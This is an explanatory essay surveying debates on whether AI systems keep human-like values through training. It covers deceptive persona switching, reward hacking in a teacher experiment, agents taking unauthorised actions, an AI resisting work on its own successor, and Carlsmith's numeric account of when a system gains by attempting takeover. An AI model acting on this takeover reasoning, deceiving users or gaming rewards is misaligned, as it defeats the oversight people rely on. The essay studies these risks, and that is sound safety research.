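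Bostock claims only that the two processes are different, and doesn't claim to know exactly how either forms values. If one person fires a paintball at a wall in the dark and a friend later shoots an arrow at the same wall, the arrow will probably miss the paint. The comparison assumes the target is small. If many outcomes would be acceptable, two different processes could both reach an acceptable one.

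### Objections to Bostock's argument

One reader of the essay pointed out that people who tried to become superintelligent would have no example to follow either. Selecting embryos seems fairly safe but could raise intelligence only so far, and altering adult brains directly might disturb people's values as much as reinforcement learning disturbs a model's. There may therefore be no known way to make any agent, human or AI, smarter without breaking what made it safe. This weakens Bostock's comparison but gives no reason to trust the AI route, since people who enhanced themselves slowly could at least stop when the diaries no longer matched.

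Another reader expects traits to persist because a model never has to start predicting what a superintelligence would do. Each round of training alters the model from the last round, so habits that developers have strengthened should mostly carry over. On this view, the danger arises earlier, if the model learns to display virtue without caring about it. Such a model might behave differently once it had power, even though its values had not changed.

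A trait that mostly survives each round of training may still fade over many rounds. If each round preserved 99.9% of a trait's strength, about 37% would remain after 1,000 rounds. Developers could counter this by repeating the character training between rounds, provided they could still recognise good character in a system more capable than they are.

A third reply is that reinforcement learning rewards the model's own attempts. The ordinary Assistant could have written any of them, so the result may be the same character succeeding more often. Picking one attempt out of 16 supplies at most four bits of selection, equivalent to four yes-or-no choices, which limits how far a single step can move the model towards anything dangerous. But a thousand such picks could supply up to 4,000 bits. The best attempts may also rely less on the parts of the network that predict ordinary people, in which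 case rewarding them would gradually weaken those parts.

Developers might also postpone the problem by having a model simulate a human-level AI safety researcher. A model could plausibly do this because its training text describes plenty of competent human researchers. Many copies could then work out how to build something smarter without losing its values. Bostock expects commercial pressure to interfere. Bostock thinks Anthropic would retrain a future Claude that refused to help build its successor, and that the drive to write code for Anthropic would survive longest.

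### Capability from goal-seeking

Steven Byrnes, who doubts that imitators can keep learning, reaches a bleaker conclusion in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026). A program that acted at random would never build a successful company, so if an AI system does build one, something must explain how it found the right actions. Byrnes thinks that in practice either the system imitates people who know what to do, or it has desires about the future and searches for actions that fulfil them. He calls the second consequentialism, by which he means a way of choosing actions, not the ethical theory of the same name.

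Byrnes believes that current language models get almost all their ability from imitation, and that they aren't ruthless because most of the people they imitate aren't. A system that searches for whatever achieves a goal isn't restrained in this way. If a powerful planner is told that it is good for the user to be happy, it looks for the surest way to make her happy, which might be to drug her. If it is told that lying is bad, it may learn only to avoid getting caught. Byrnes says that anyone who built reinforcement learning agents in the 2010s will remember behaviour like this.

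He then argues that imitation can't take a system far beyond its data. If language models keep relying on it, they will never become superintelligent, and someone will eventually build another kind of system that can. If someone does make language models superintelligent, it will be by giving them the full power of goal-seeking. Either way, the capability will come from something that human text did not shape.

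Byrnes's main evidence is humanity. Our Stone Age ancestors had no texts about science and industry to learn from, yet their descendants invented both. He attributes this to goal-seeking in the human brain, which evolution restrained with social instincts. He thinks nobody yet knows how to give an AI system an equivalent restraint.

But people are also evidence that goal-seeking and restraint can go together. A sales manager, for example, can drop a target after noticing that meeting it would require cheating customers. One of Byrnes's readers suggested that a model might learn both traits by imitation, then use them to direct its own further learning. Byrnes answers that a system that keeps learning needs some way to decide which new ideas to keep. He thinks only success at an objective can do this reliably for long, and that this standard would eventually outweigh whatever the system had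 learned from people.

Byrnes's argument depends on a claim about where capability comes from. For current models, he cites 2025 research that plays down the contribution of reinforcement learning, but a reader objected that developers now use much more of it. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that some of their agents had taken unauthorised actions. This shows that training had not reliably kept those agents within their limits, but not whether goal-seeking had displaced values they had learned from human text.

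### Agency outside the persona

If a system's goals come from somewhere other than the character it plays, giving it a good character won't be enough. Marks and colleagues leave open how much of an assistant's behaviour the character explains. At one extreme, called the shoggoth view after a monster from horror fiction, the network has aims of its own and wears the Assistant as a mask. At the other, the network is like an operating system that runs the simulation but has no goals of its own, so any goals belong to the character.

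Between these extremes, post-training might produce a simple mechanism that chooses which character to play. Suppose a model can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to be well informed but to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play a version of Alice who lies. Or it could play an honest Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob doesn't know what happened, so neither character lies, and a developer who examined only the characters' honesty would miss that the system deceives its users.

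Marks and colleagues describe an experiment in which a coin toss decides which of two tasks the Assistant will do. Heads means calculating the odds of rolling a seven with two dice, and tails means writing a program for poisoning a city's water supply. The text breaks off just before the user reports the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 variations, its base model usually gave each outcome a probability of about 50%.

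The Assistant's preferences had therefore affected words attributed to someone else. The network may have adopted those preferences as its own, or the Assistant's traits may appear in everything the network writes. Other observations count against a strong shoggoth view. When the input isn't a dialogue, post-trained models mostly continue it as a base model would, with no sign of a consistent goal. Marks and colleagues think the evidence so far doesn't strongly favour any of these views.

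Marks and colleagues are also unsure what heavier reinforcement learning will do. Programs that started from random parameters have reached superhuman strength at chess and Go without training on human games, so a system can learn to pursue a goal skilfully without simulating a human character. A language model, however, starts reinforcement learning already able to simulate people pursuing all sorts of goals. Marks and colleagues expect training to reuse this ability when it can, much as evolution adapted the same forelimb bones to different purposes.

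A model is less likely to reuse characters from its training text as its work becomes less like human work. One example they give is a system that reads industrial sensors or directly runs equipment in hundreds of factories, which no character in that text has done. They expect much larger amounts of post-training to give new kinds of agency more opportunity to form. Post-training grew substantially during 2025, and they didn't notice the persona model becoming a worse guide to how assistants behave, but they report this only as an impression, without measurements.

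### The penalty for straying from the base model

Developers can also discourage reinforcement learning from moving a model too far from where it started. They subtract a penalty from the reward, so that training maximises

average reward − β × KL(π‖π₀)

Here π is the model in training and π₀ is the starting model, often one trained only to imitate. The second term is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence, but averaged over the new model's answers instead of human text, and β sets the penalty per unit of divergence. Engineers call this KL regularisation. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) explains that it can prevent unstable behaviour and stop a model from fitting an imperfect scorer too closely.

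*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the model that does best on this objective. For each possible answer y with reward R(y),

π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) × e^(R(y)/β)

Training multiplies the starting probability of each answer by a factor that grows with its reward, then rescales the results so they add up to 1. For example, the starting model might give a certain answer one time in a million, and the scorer might assign that answer a reward of 1 and every other answer a reward of 0.

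| β | How often the best model gives the rare answer |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.015% |
| 0.1 | 2.2% |
| 0.07 | 62% |
| 0.05 | 99.8% |

The formula partly supports the hope that human-like behaviour survives. Two answers with the same reward keep the original ratio of their probabilities. If developers reward a model only for correct code, the best model still confronts the friend who padded the expenses claim 70% of the time and keeps quiet 30% of the time, as the imitator did. Real training is less precise, because the same parameters affect both coding and advice. An answer with a probability of exactly zero in the starting model stays at zero whatever its reward.

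Where the scorer does prefer one answer, the penalty protects less than it might appear to. A model that always gives the one-in-a-million answer has a divergence of ln(1,000,000), or 13.8 nats. If the answer is 1,000 tokens long, that is 0.014 nats per token, so a developer who watches the per-token average might hardly notice it. Always choosing one of two equally likely phrases adds 0.69 nats, so twenty harmless choices of wording add about as much divergence as the one-in-a-million answer. The penalty measures how unusual a behaviour is for the starting model, regardless of how much harm it does.

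Rare but very large scoring errors are worse. Suppose the scorer mistakenly gives the one-in-a-million answer a reward of 1,000. A model that gives that answer once in a hundred times raises its average reward by about 10 and incurs a penalty of only 0.08 nats. *Catastrophic Goodhart* argues that the penalty doesn't solve the problem when errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, which roughly means that enormous errors are not rare enough to ignore.

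### Imitators as anchors

Cohen and Hutter consider pure imitators very unlikely to cause human extinction. They are more worried about reinforcement learning that penalizes a system for departing from an imitator. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) note that developers want a system to stay close to people they trust, but the penalty keeps it close only to a model of those people. For example, an accountant may have no chance of forging a signature, while a model of her puts the chance at one in a million. The penalty for forgery would be infinite if it were based on the accountant, but it is 13.8 nats when based on the model.

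Next-token training does little to close this gap, because it hardly penalises a model for giving a small probability to things people never do. The gap matters most in new situations, where a careful imitator can't be sure what people would do and so has to give some probability to many different actions.

Cohen and colleagues prove a version of this for an idealised imitator that considers every program that might describe how people behave and gives shorter programs more weight. For any such program, there is another that behaves identically until some event that has never happened before, then does whatever earns the most reward. Until the event happens, the data can't count against the second program, which has less weight only because it is longer.

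If the extra instructions take 1,000 bits, the second program has at least 2^−1000 times the first program's weight. A reinforcement learning system can therefore switch to pursuing reward for a penalty of no more than about 693 nats, even if no one in the data ever behaved this way. The system incurs this penalty only once, so over a million tokens the average is below 0.0007 nats per token.

More data barely helps. As the imitator sees more of the world, fewer simple events are new to it, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest new event still to come grows extremely slowly. They compare this to self-driving cars, which still meet unprecedented road conditions after training on enormous amounts of driving data.

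They also ran an experiment with Mixtral, an openly available base model. They used one copy to write a student's side of a conversation and trained a second system with reinforcement learning to write the teacher's side. The teacher's reward depended on how positive an automatic scorer rated the student's replies. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens, and they capped the teacher's total divergence from Mixtral at 10 nats in some runs and 20 in others.

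With a limit of 20 nats, the teacher learned to give empty replies. The student then did the same, and the scorer gave each empty reply a neutral 0.5. The teacher used much of the 20 nats at the start to establish this pattern, after which empty replies were the natural continuation and used very few. It also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more empty replies into the conversation. With a limit of 10 nats, the teacher moved towards the same behaviour but couldn't fully enforce it.

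An allowance of 10 nats corresponds to odds of about one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who keeps saying nothing to a student who writes "I didn't want to bother you". So the teacher had probably moved further from real people than from Mixtral. In transcript comparisons, GPT-3.5 Turbo rated the original model's teaching better than the 20-nat teacher's 88.7% of the time.

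The experiment produced only a silent teacher, which is far from a catastrophe, and the proof assumes an ideal reasoner, which no real system is. The experiment also didn't confirm the argument's claim that behaviour earning nearly the maximum reward tends to be simple. It did show that reinforcement learning can use up a small allowance on a simple pattern that few people would follow.

As an alternative, Cohen and colleagues propose an imitator that gives each action the lowest probability it has under any plausible account of the person. If the chance that the accountant would approve an odd payment is 30%, 10% and zero under three accounts, the imitator uses zero. When the accounts differ so much that little total probability is left across all actions, the system asks a person for help. Nobody has found a practical way to build this with present methods, and Cohen and colleagues say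 that avoiding very inhuman behaviour could also limit how far a system surpasses people.

### Adding examples of good AI conduct

Developers can supply some of the examples that human text lacks. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, varying only the text about AI in the training data. For one model, they added documents written by other language models, such as news articles and stories, in which AI systems behaved well when the stakes were high. These documents made up about 1% of that model's training text. Many described a system that considered a harmful action and explained why it decided against it.

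The researchers then asked each model to choose between two actions in each of 4,174 situations. In one situation, an AI is designing its successor and can make it faithful to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the AI's own goals. The added documents covered situations like those in the first column of results below, but the researchers wrote none for those in the second column.

| Training text | Harmful choices, topics covered by added documents | Harmful choices, other topics |
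|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones, and the improvement carried over to topics the examples didn't cover. When the models had all received the same post-training and were told to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples made the harmful choice 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The examples also helped when Tice and colleagues added them only in the last 1% of base-model training. Average scores on tests of general ability fell by two to four percentage points.

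These results come from small models choosing between two written options. The post-training included no reinforcement learning on checkable problems, so the experiment doesn't test the stage that worries Bostock and Byrnes. The documents also didn't protect the models against emergent misalignment. Because people had decided which option was right before the documents existed, the method can give a model examples of conduct that people can already describe, but not judgements that nobody has reached.

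### When later training conflicts with the examples

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested how well values taught this way survive further training. They invented a world in which an AI dispatcher chooses a crew for a trading voyage. One set of documents described dispatchers who followed a charter of seven rules, and another described dispatchers who maximised profit. After each model's main text training, the researchers trained it on one of the two sets, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples of choosing a crew.

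In the first test, following the charter and seeking profit led to the same choice of crew in every example, so the examples didn't show which motive was behind the choice. The earlier documents determined which motive the model learned. When the researchers later gave GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, choices on which the two motives differed, the version that had read about the charter followed it 90% of the time.

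They then replaced 164 (2%) of the examples with ones where the dispatcher violated the charter by taking the more profitable crew. The same model now followed the charter only 13% of the time, although it had read 190 million tokens about it. The reverse test also weakened the profit motive, from 92% to 46%. In conversation, the two charter-trained versions still described and endorsed the charter about equally often, so a developer who only asked about their values would have missed the change.

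This result is some evidence against the hope that good traits persist. Developers who use reinforcement learning on thousands of programming tasks may find it hard to ensure that none of them rewards a shortcut, and a few that do could have the same effect as the 164 examples. However, the conflicting examples came from the same narrow task as the test, where they were the only direct evidence about which motive should take priority, whereas many more kinds of example support an assistant's kindness.

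A second test comes closer to the problem of choices that nobody has demonstrated, because the fine-tuning examples illustrated only five of the charter's seven rules. The other two appeared only in the earlier documents. Training on those documents raised the rate at which GLM-4.5-Air followed the two missing rules from 19% to 53%, and the rate for a smaller model, Gemma 3 27B, from 26% to 37%. When Baines and colleagues also replaced the documents' worked examples of those two rules with general descriptions, the gains shrank but did not disappear, which suggests that much of the improvement came from the examples.

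Finally, they trained a version of Gemma 4 with reinforcement learning instead of fine-tuning on examples. They again rewarded choices on which the charter and the profit motive agreed, so the reward did not favour profit over the rules. With ordinary fine-tuning, a model trained on documents about the charter was 34 percentage points more likely to follow it than a comparison model. With reinforcement learning and no written reasoning, the difference was 8 points, and both models mostly chose profit. When the model could reason in writing before answering, the charter documents made a moderate difference, which shrank slightly during reinforcement learning.

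Baines and colleagues note that AI companies may use better methods than the published ones they tested, and they cite earlier work in which some effects of such documents survived reinforcement learning. In their own experiment, the model still remembered what it had read. In its written reasoning, it often used the charter to narrow down the crews, sometimes quoting it word for word, but then picked the most profitable one anyway.

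## How closely human values must be matched

Nobody in this dispute expects a system to learn human values perfectly. The dispatcher trained on a charter departed from it in one choice out of ten even at its best, and optimists who compare values to faces claim only that the learned version will be close. People who agree on the size of the gap can still disagree about whether it would be a nuisance or a catastrophe.

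### A future with one value missing

Yudkowsky set out the pessimistic view in *Value is Fragile* (2009). He claims that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it inherit human morals in reliable detail. He imagines minds that have every human value except one. A mind without boredom finds the best possible experience and replays it until the end of time. Another wants the feelings that come with love and discovery but doesn't care whether they are about anything real, so it feels that it has found the perfect lover without ever meeting anyone. A third places no value on consciousness and fills the universe with real discoveries that nobody is there to enjoy, though Yudkowsky isn't sure such a mind is possible. He thinks there is more than one value whose loss alone would leave the future almost worthless, but he doesn't think this is true of every value.

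He doesn't object to a strange future. If things go well, he expects a galaxy of beings whose lives he couldn't begin to understand. But he doesn't expect a superintelligence to notice that endless repetition is pointless, because he regards human boredom as an accident of evolution. A system that maximises something explores only until further exploration is no longer worthwhile, then repeats the best option it has found. To change for the better, it would need a standard for what counts as better, and he says the human standard exists only in human brains. That last claim is now out of date, because a model trained on human text contains some version of the standard, though it may not act on it.

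The loss from omitting a human value depends on how that value relates to the others. Suppose a future has 100 units of resources to divide between pleasure, P, and novelty, N. If each is worthless without the other, the value of the future might be √(P × N). If they are separate goods with diminishing returns, it might be √P + √N. The table gives the value of four futures as a share of the best possible.

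| Spent on pleasure | Spent on novelty | Each worthless alone | Separate goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 100% | 100% |
| 90 | 10 | 60% | 89% |
| 99 | 1 | 20% | 77% |
| 100 | 0 | 0% | 71% |

A system that cares too little about novelty might choose the 90/10 split, which is a real loss on either view but not a disaster. A system with no concept of novelty would choose the bottom row, which is a disaster only if pleasure is worthless without novelty. Yudkowsky's examples all resemble the bottom row. Grace has objected that these examples are rather particular kinds of small difference, as Carlsmith notes in *An even deeper atheism*.

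Carlsmith finds the nearest thing to a more general argument in an idea called extremal Goodhart. Two measures that agree on familiar options may become unrelated across the far larger range of options that a powerful system can search. If they do, the outcome that scores highest on the wrong measure is no better by the right measure than an outcome picked at random, and a random arrangement of matter is worthless. He adds that the argument is incomplete without an explanation of when and why the measures stop agreeing.

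### People judged by the same standard

The argument also applies to humans, where it leads to conclusions most people would reject. Some of Carlsmith's friends think a universe of endlessly repeated bliss would be fine, and others don't mind if the bliss comes from a simulation. By the standard of *Value is Fragile*, these friends would ruin the future. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, get on well with negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering. But with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians might prefer it empty. Even one person's values shift a little when she reads a book or falls in love, so by the same argument she couldn't safely trust the person she will be next year with the future.

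Carlsmith doesn't hold this view. He thinks a great many people would do far better with the universe than a machine that maximizes paperclips. This could be because people would agree if they reflected long enough, but he calls that a convenient hypothesis that nobody has defended. Or small differences may matter less than the argument implies, in which case they may matter less for AI systems too. He grants that AI systems differ from people much more than people differ from each other, but the argument includes no threshold for how much difference is too much.

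### One goal in 10³⁰

In *The Standard Analogy*, Doomimir supposes that a survivable future requires people to specify 100 bits of a superintelligence's goals. Each bit halves the possibilities, so 100 bits pick out one goal in 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. (Doomimir calls this a "trillion trillion trillionth", which is nearly 800,000 times too small.) He accepts that hard work can make networks behave in more human ways, which might specify a few of the bits. If it specified ten, a random choice among the remaining goals would still succeed only about once in 1.2 × 10²⁷ attempts.

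He compares this to recovering Shakespeare's lost plays by training a Markov generator on the surviving ones. This simple program chooses each word based on which words usually follow the last few. It is far more likely than random typing to reproduce a lost play, but its chance is still almost zero.

Simplicia asks how much it would matter if a reconstruction of Shakespeare's words were merely plausible. A historian who wants the words he actually wrote would consider a convincing imitation a forgery, but a theatre audience might get most of what it wanted from one. Simplicia suspects that she and Doomimir really disagree about how closely human values must be matched to secure a given share of the future's value. The dialogue ends before they settle this.

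The number of bits needed also depends on where the search starts. Picking out "the cat sat on the mat" from all strings of 22 letters and spaces takes about 105 bits. With a good language model, at about 0.71 bits per character, it would take only about 16, because the model already gives ordinary English a higher probability than random strings. Similarly, a goal that takes 100 bits to specify from scratch may take far fewer for a system that has learned from text what people care about. If the system has a million concepts that could serve as its goal, and one of them is close enough to human goodness, 20 bits would pick it out. A developer who collects 10,000 human choices between pairs of answers could in principle obtain up to 10,000 bits.

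Simplicia relies on something like this when she defends present methods. She sees little danger in using some reinforcement learning to steer a system if text prediction supplies most of the bits by copying how people think. She would worry more if the system's core abilities came from reinforcement learning.

Doomimir replies that developers have optimised such a system for seeming good to them. Counting bits doesn't rebut this, because one of the million concepts might be "good" and another "what raters approve of", and all 10,000 choices might fit both. A single bit would decide between them, but it would have to come from a case in which the raters were wrong and somebody knew it. Text prediction therefore greatly weakens the argument that the target is too small to hit, but the developer still can't tell which of two nearby targets the system has hit.

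### A miss that isn't close

Yudkowsky no longer puts much weight on near misses, such as an AI that cares about love and fun but not music. In a comment that Carlsmith quotes, he explains that his 2025 book with Soares makes little use of the old fragility argument because current technology is too poor to get that close to human values. He expects an AI whose goals look roughly right in training but whose favourite outcome is nothing like what its developers hoped for.

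The book argues that training favours whatever mixture of drives produces rewarded behaviour. With so many drives, at least one is likely to be open-ended, meaning the system could always satisfy it better by using more matter and energy. A superintelligence with such a drive could take control of the world and would then make the future it liked best, which would be worthless to people. Simplicia's plausible approximation doesn't answer this argument, because Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect developers to get one.

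The online supplement *If current AIs are mostly weird in extreme cases, what's the problem?* defends the argument by treating the weirdness as evidence that these AIs are pursuing something other than what their developers intended. It adds that extreme cases will become common, since a superintelligence would have options that no person or AI has ever had. It compares this with food, almost all of which is now extreme by the standards of what our ancestors could find.

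A low failure rate can be misleading if extreme cases are rare now but may become common. Suppose an assistant behaves badly only in extreme cases, and in half of those. If they make up 0.2% of its present work, it misbehaves 0.1% of the time and looks very reliable. If they rose to 90% of its work, it would misbehave 45% of the time, even though the assistant itself had not changed. This calculation assumes that the assistant handles new kinds of extreme case no better than the old ones, and that developers don't train it on them as they appear.

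### Refusing to seize power

Carlsmith answered the book in a 2025 essay on how human-like safe motivations need to be, written shortly before he joined Anthropic. He finds it plausible that present methods produce strange motivations, but less likely than the comparison with evolution suggests. Natural selection couldn't make our ancestors want genetic fitness because they had no concept of it, whereas a language model has learned what "honest" and "helpful" mean before post-training begins. He also thinks pessimists read the evidence selectively. Many of them counted the erratic behavior of Sydney, the Bing chatbot, as evidence, but they don't seem to count the good behavior of later chatbots.

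Carlsmith then supposes that an AI's motivations are strange. He accepts that a system pursuing long-term outcomes with great force needs values that are exactly right, or at least needs to give real weight to something that is. Yudkowsky uses the term "sovereign" for a system that people could trust to run everything without correction. Carlsmith doesn't want anyone to build one, because even a sovereign with perfect values would take over the world, though people would like what it did afterwards. He would rather have systems that follow instructions safely and let people correct them or switch them off, a property called corrigibility.

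Corrigibility mostly requires a system to reject certain actions, and he argues that an imperfect concept may be enough for that. An AI system that cares about "schmonesty", which matches honesty throughout training but differs in some other cases, may still refuse to lie in the cases that matter. Two honest people would probably disagree about whether some bizarre statement counts as a lie, but nobody concludes from this that either person will cheat them.

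Carlsmith also draws a comparison with image recognition, where a program can reliably identify new photographs of cats even though adversarial examples fool it. Asking for the most cat-like image possible is a much harder test of its concept of a cat. Critics use the same distinction against the argument from faces. Carlsmith hopes that an honest system would treat honesty as a filter, rejecting lies and then choosing among the remaining options on other grounds. He says nobody has shown corrigibility to be fragile in the way Yudkowsky says value is.

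A system's values also affect whether it would try to take over. In Carlsmith's account, this depends on how satisfied it is with the alternative, how much it wants power, how much it fears failure and how strongly it objects to the methods. Suppose a system rates life under human control at 99, a successful takeover at 100 and a failed attempt at 0. It gains from an attempt only if its chance of success is above 99%. A second system that rates life under human control at 10 gains if its chance is above 10%. If both dislike the necessary deceit enough to subtract 30 points from any attempt, the second system needs a chance above 40%, and the first would never try.

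So a close but imperfect match can provide a lot of safety when takeover is difficult, but much less when it is easy. At a 99.9% chance of success, even the contented system gains by trying to take over, unless it objects to the methods. Carlsmith thinks that Yudkowsky and Soares generally assume a superintelligence could take over with almost no downside. He wants developers to restrict what their systems can do, to keep this assumption false for as long as possible.

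He doesn't claim that corrigibility is easy. A system told to make money without lying may find a way to seize power that involves no lies, and if it has thousands of possible routes, blocking one doesn't help much. The penalty for lying is also hard to set. If it is 10 points, the system will turn down a lie that gains it 8 and tell one that gains it 1,000. If it is infinite, the system may refuse to say anything that has a one-in-a-million chance of being false. These problems would arise even if the system's concepts were perfectly human. Strange concepts make them worse, because people can't easily predict how they will apply to a new case.

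Carlsmith expects that future systems could do much useful work, including research on making their successors safe, if they follow instructions about as reliably as the chatbots of 2025. The unauthorised actions that OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents took in 2026 are a reason not to assume that agents with more freedom will be as reliable. Carlsmith also calls it extremely dangerous to rely on strange motives in systems smarter than people, and would use earlier systems to find an alternative.

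### Three standards for an imitator

Much of this disagreement arises because people hold the system to different standards. Suppose an assistant looks after a retired bus driver's savings. If it is as good as a decent person, it doesn't steal, it tells him when it has made a mistake, and it doesn't talk him into risks he wouldn't want. Human writing contains many examples of this behavior. An assistant that learned it imperfectly might sometimes give poor advice, and the driver, his daughter or a court could put things right.

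Suppose the same assistant manages the savings of a hundred million people. A slight preference for familiar companies, harmless in one account, could decide which businesses in a country survive. No court could easily reverse that, and the assistant would have far more opportunity to hide its mistakes. To be safe with this much power, it would have to recognise these risks and accept limits that a decent person has never needed. Human text is less help here because few people have held such power, and many of them abused it. Most decent people have also lived among laws and neighbours that would have stopped them from behaving badly, so their good conduct is weak evidence of what they would do without those restraints.

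The assistant could meet both of these standards and still be wrong about what the savings should be used for. Perhaps people who thought long enough would decide that they owed much more to strangers, to animals or to people not yet born. To be right on reflection, the assistant's values would have to match the ones people would hold after that much thought. No person or culture meets this standard. Respectable people once fought duels and owned slaves, and nobody can say with confidence which of today's ordinary habits will look as bad.

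Some people conclude that it's unreasonable to hold a machine to a standard no human has met. They would settle for values good enough to produce a decent outcome given how much power the system has. Others reply that more powerful systems must meet a higher standard, because a system that people can no longer correct will make its mistakes permanent. They add that keeping everyone alive isn't enough, since a ruler could do that by keeping humanity in a comfortable zoo. Both sides can accept that a system under human control may have the faults of a decent person, but they disagree about whether it will stay under control.

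### Caring for ants

The standard of a decent person also assumes that the carer and the people in its care understand the world in roughly the same way. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer, a computer scientist who works on cooperation between AI systems, asks what happens when they don't. He imagines that ants have somehow made people serve them, and that the people have to do what the ants would want by the ants' own concepts. He assumes the ants' methods work as designed, so the only question is whether any design would be good enough. He presents seven designs as short memoirs by the people who live under them.

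In the memoir that opens the chapter, people build bridges for ant colonies and spear anteaters. They do this well but do nothing else, so when ants begin to die of a disease, nobody has studied diseases or knows what to do. A system that copied human conduct too narrowly could fail people in the same way. In another memoir, people get deep satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they breed them on enormous farms and release them beside the nests to have more to kill. The ants couldn't have foreseen this, and nobody could explain it to them afterwards, because they have no concept of a farm.

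Restrictions prevent some of these disasters but also limit how much the people can help the ants. If the people may study freely but still perform only their old tasks, they can identify the fungus that is killing the ants but can't stop the colonies from collapsing. If they may only give information, they can tell the ants where food is but can't explain infection. If they may take only actions an ant would recognise, they can lead a sick ant away from the nest but can't develop a drug.

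Looser rules raise different problems. In one memoir, people may do anything that leaves the anthill unchanged, and they fill Mars with laboratories and spread through the galaxy to protect ants that will never leave Earth. The ants might have liked to live on other planets in slightly different nests, but the rule doesn't allow it. In the last memoir, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences works out what ants would want if they understood what people understand. It decides that some ants would like to travel at nearly the speed of light so they could watch other colonies develop at high speed.

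The Council's task is close to Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, and Conitzer doubts that it has an answer. An ant that understood relativity would no longer be much like an ant. If the Council gave up and maximised the ants' pleasure minus their pain, it would be acting on its own idea of what is good for them. This might be acceptable if there are objective moral facts that a superintelligence could discover better than people can. But Conitzer points out that those facts might require humanity to die out gradually and be replaced by a society of lizards, and people might not accept that even if it was right.

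Conitzer discusses several limits of the comparison. AI systems may not surpass people by so much, in which case people could still follow the important decisions with enough effort and help. He isn't convinced, because human intelligence appeared only recently and he sees no reason for it to be near a maximum. People have also left a much fuller record of what they care about than ants have, including their reasons and regrets, so an AI system would have more evidence than the Council does. That record is most useful for choices that people can understand once somebody explains them.

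Conitzer acknowledges that people might settle for one of the more restricted arrangements. For example, the rule that permits only recognisable actions is meant to prevent anything like the anteater farms. But under that rule, many colonies still die of a fungus that people might have learned to cure.
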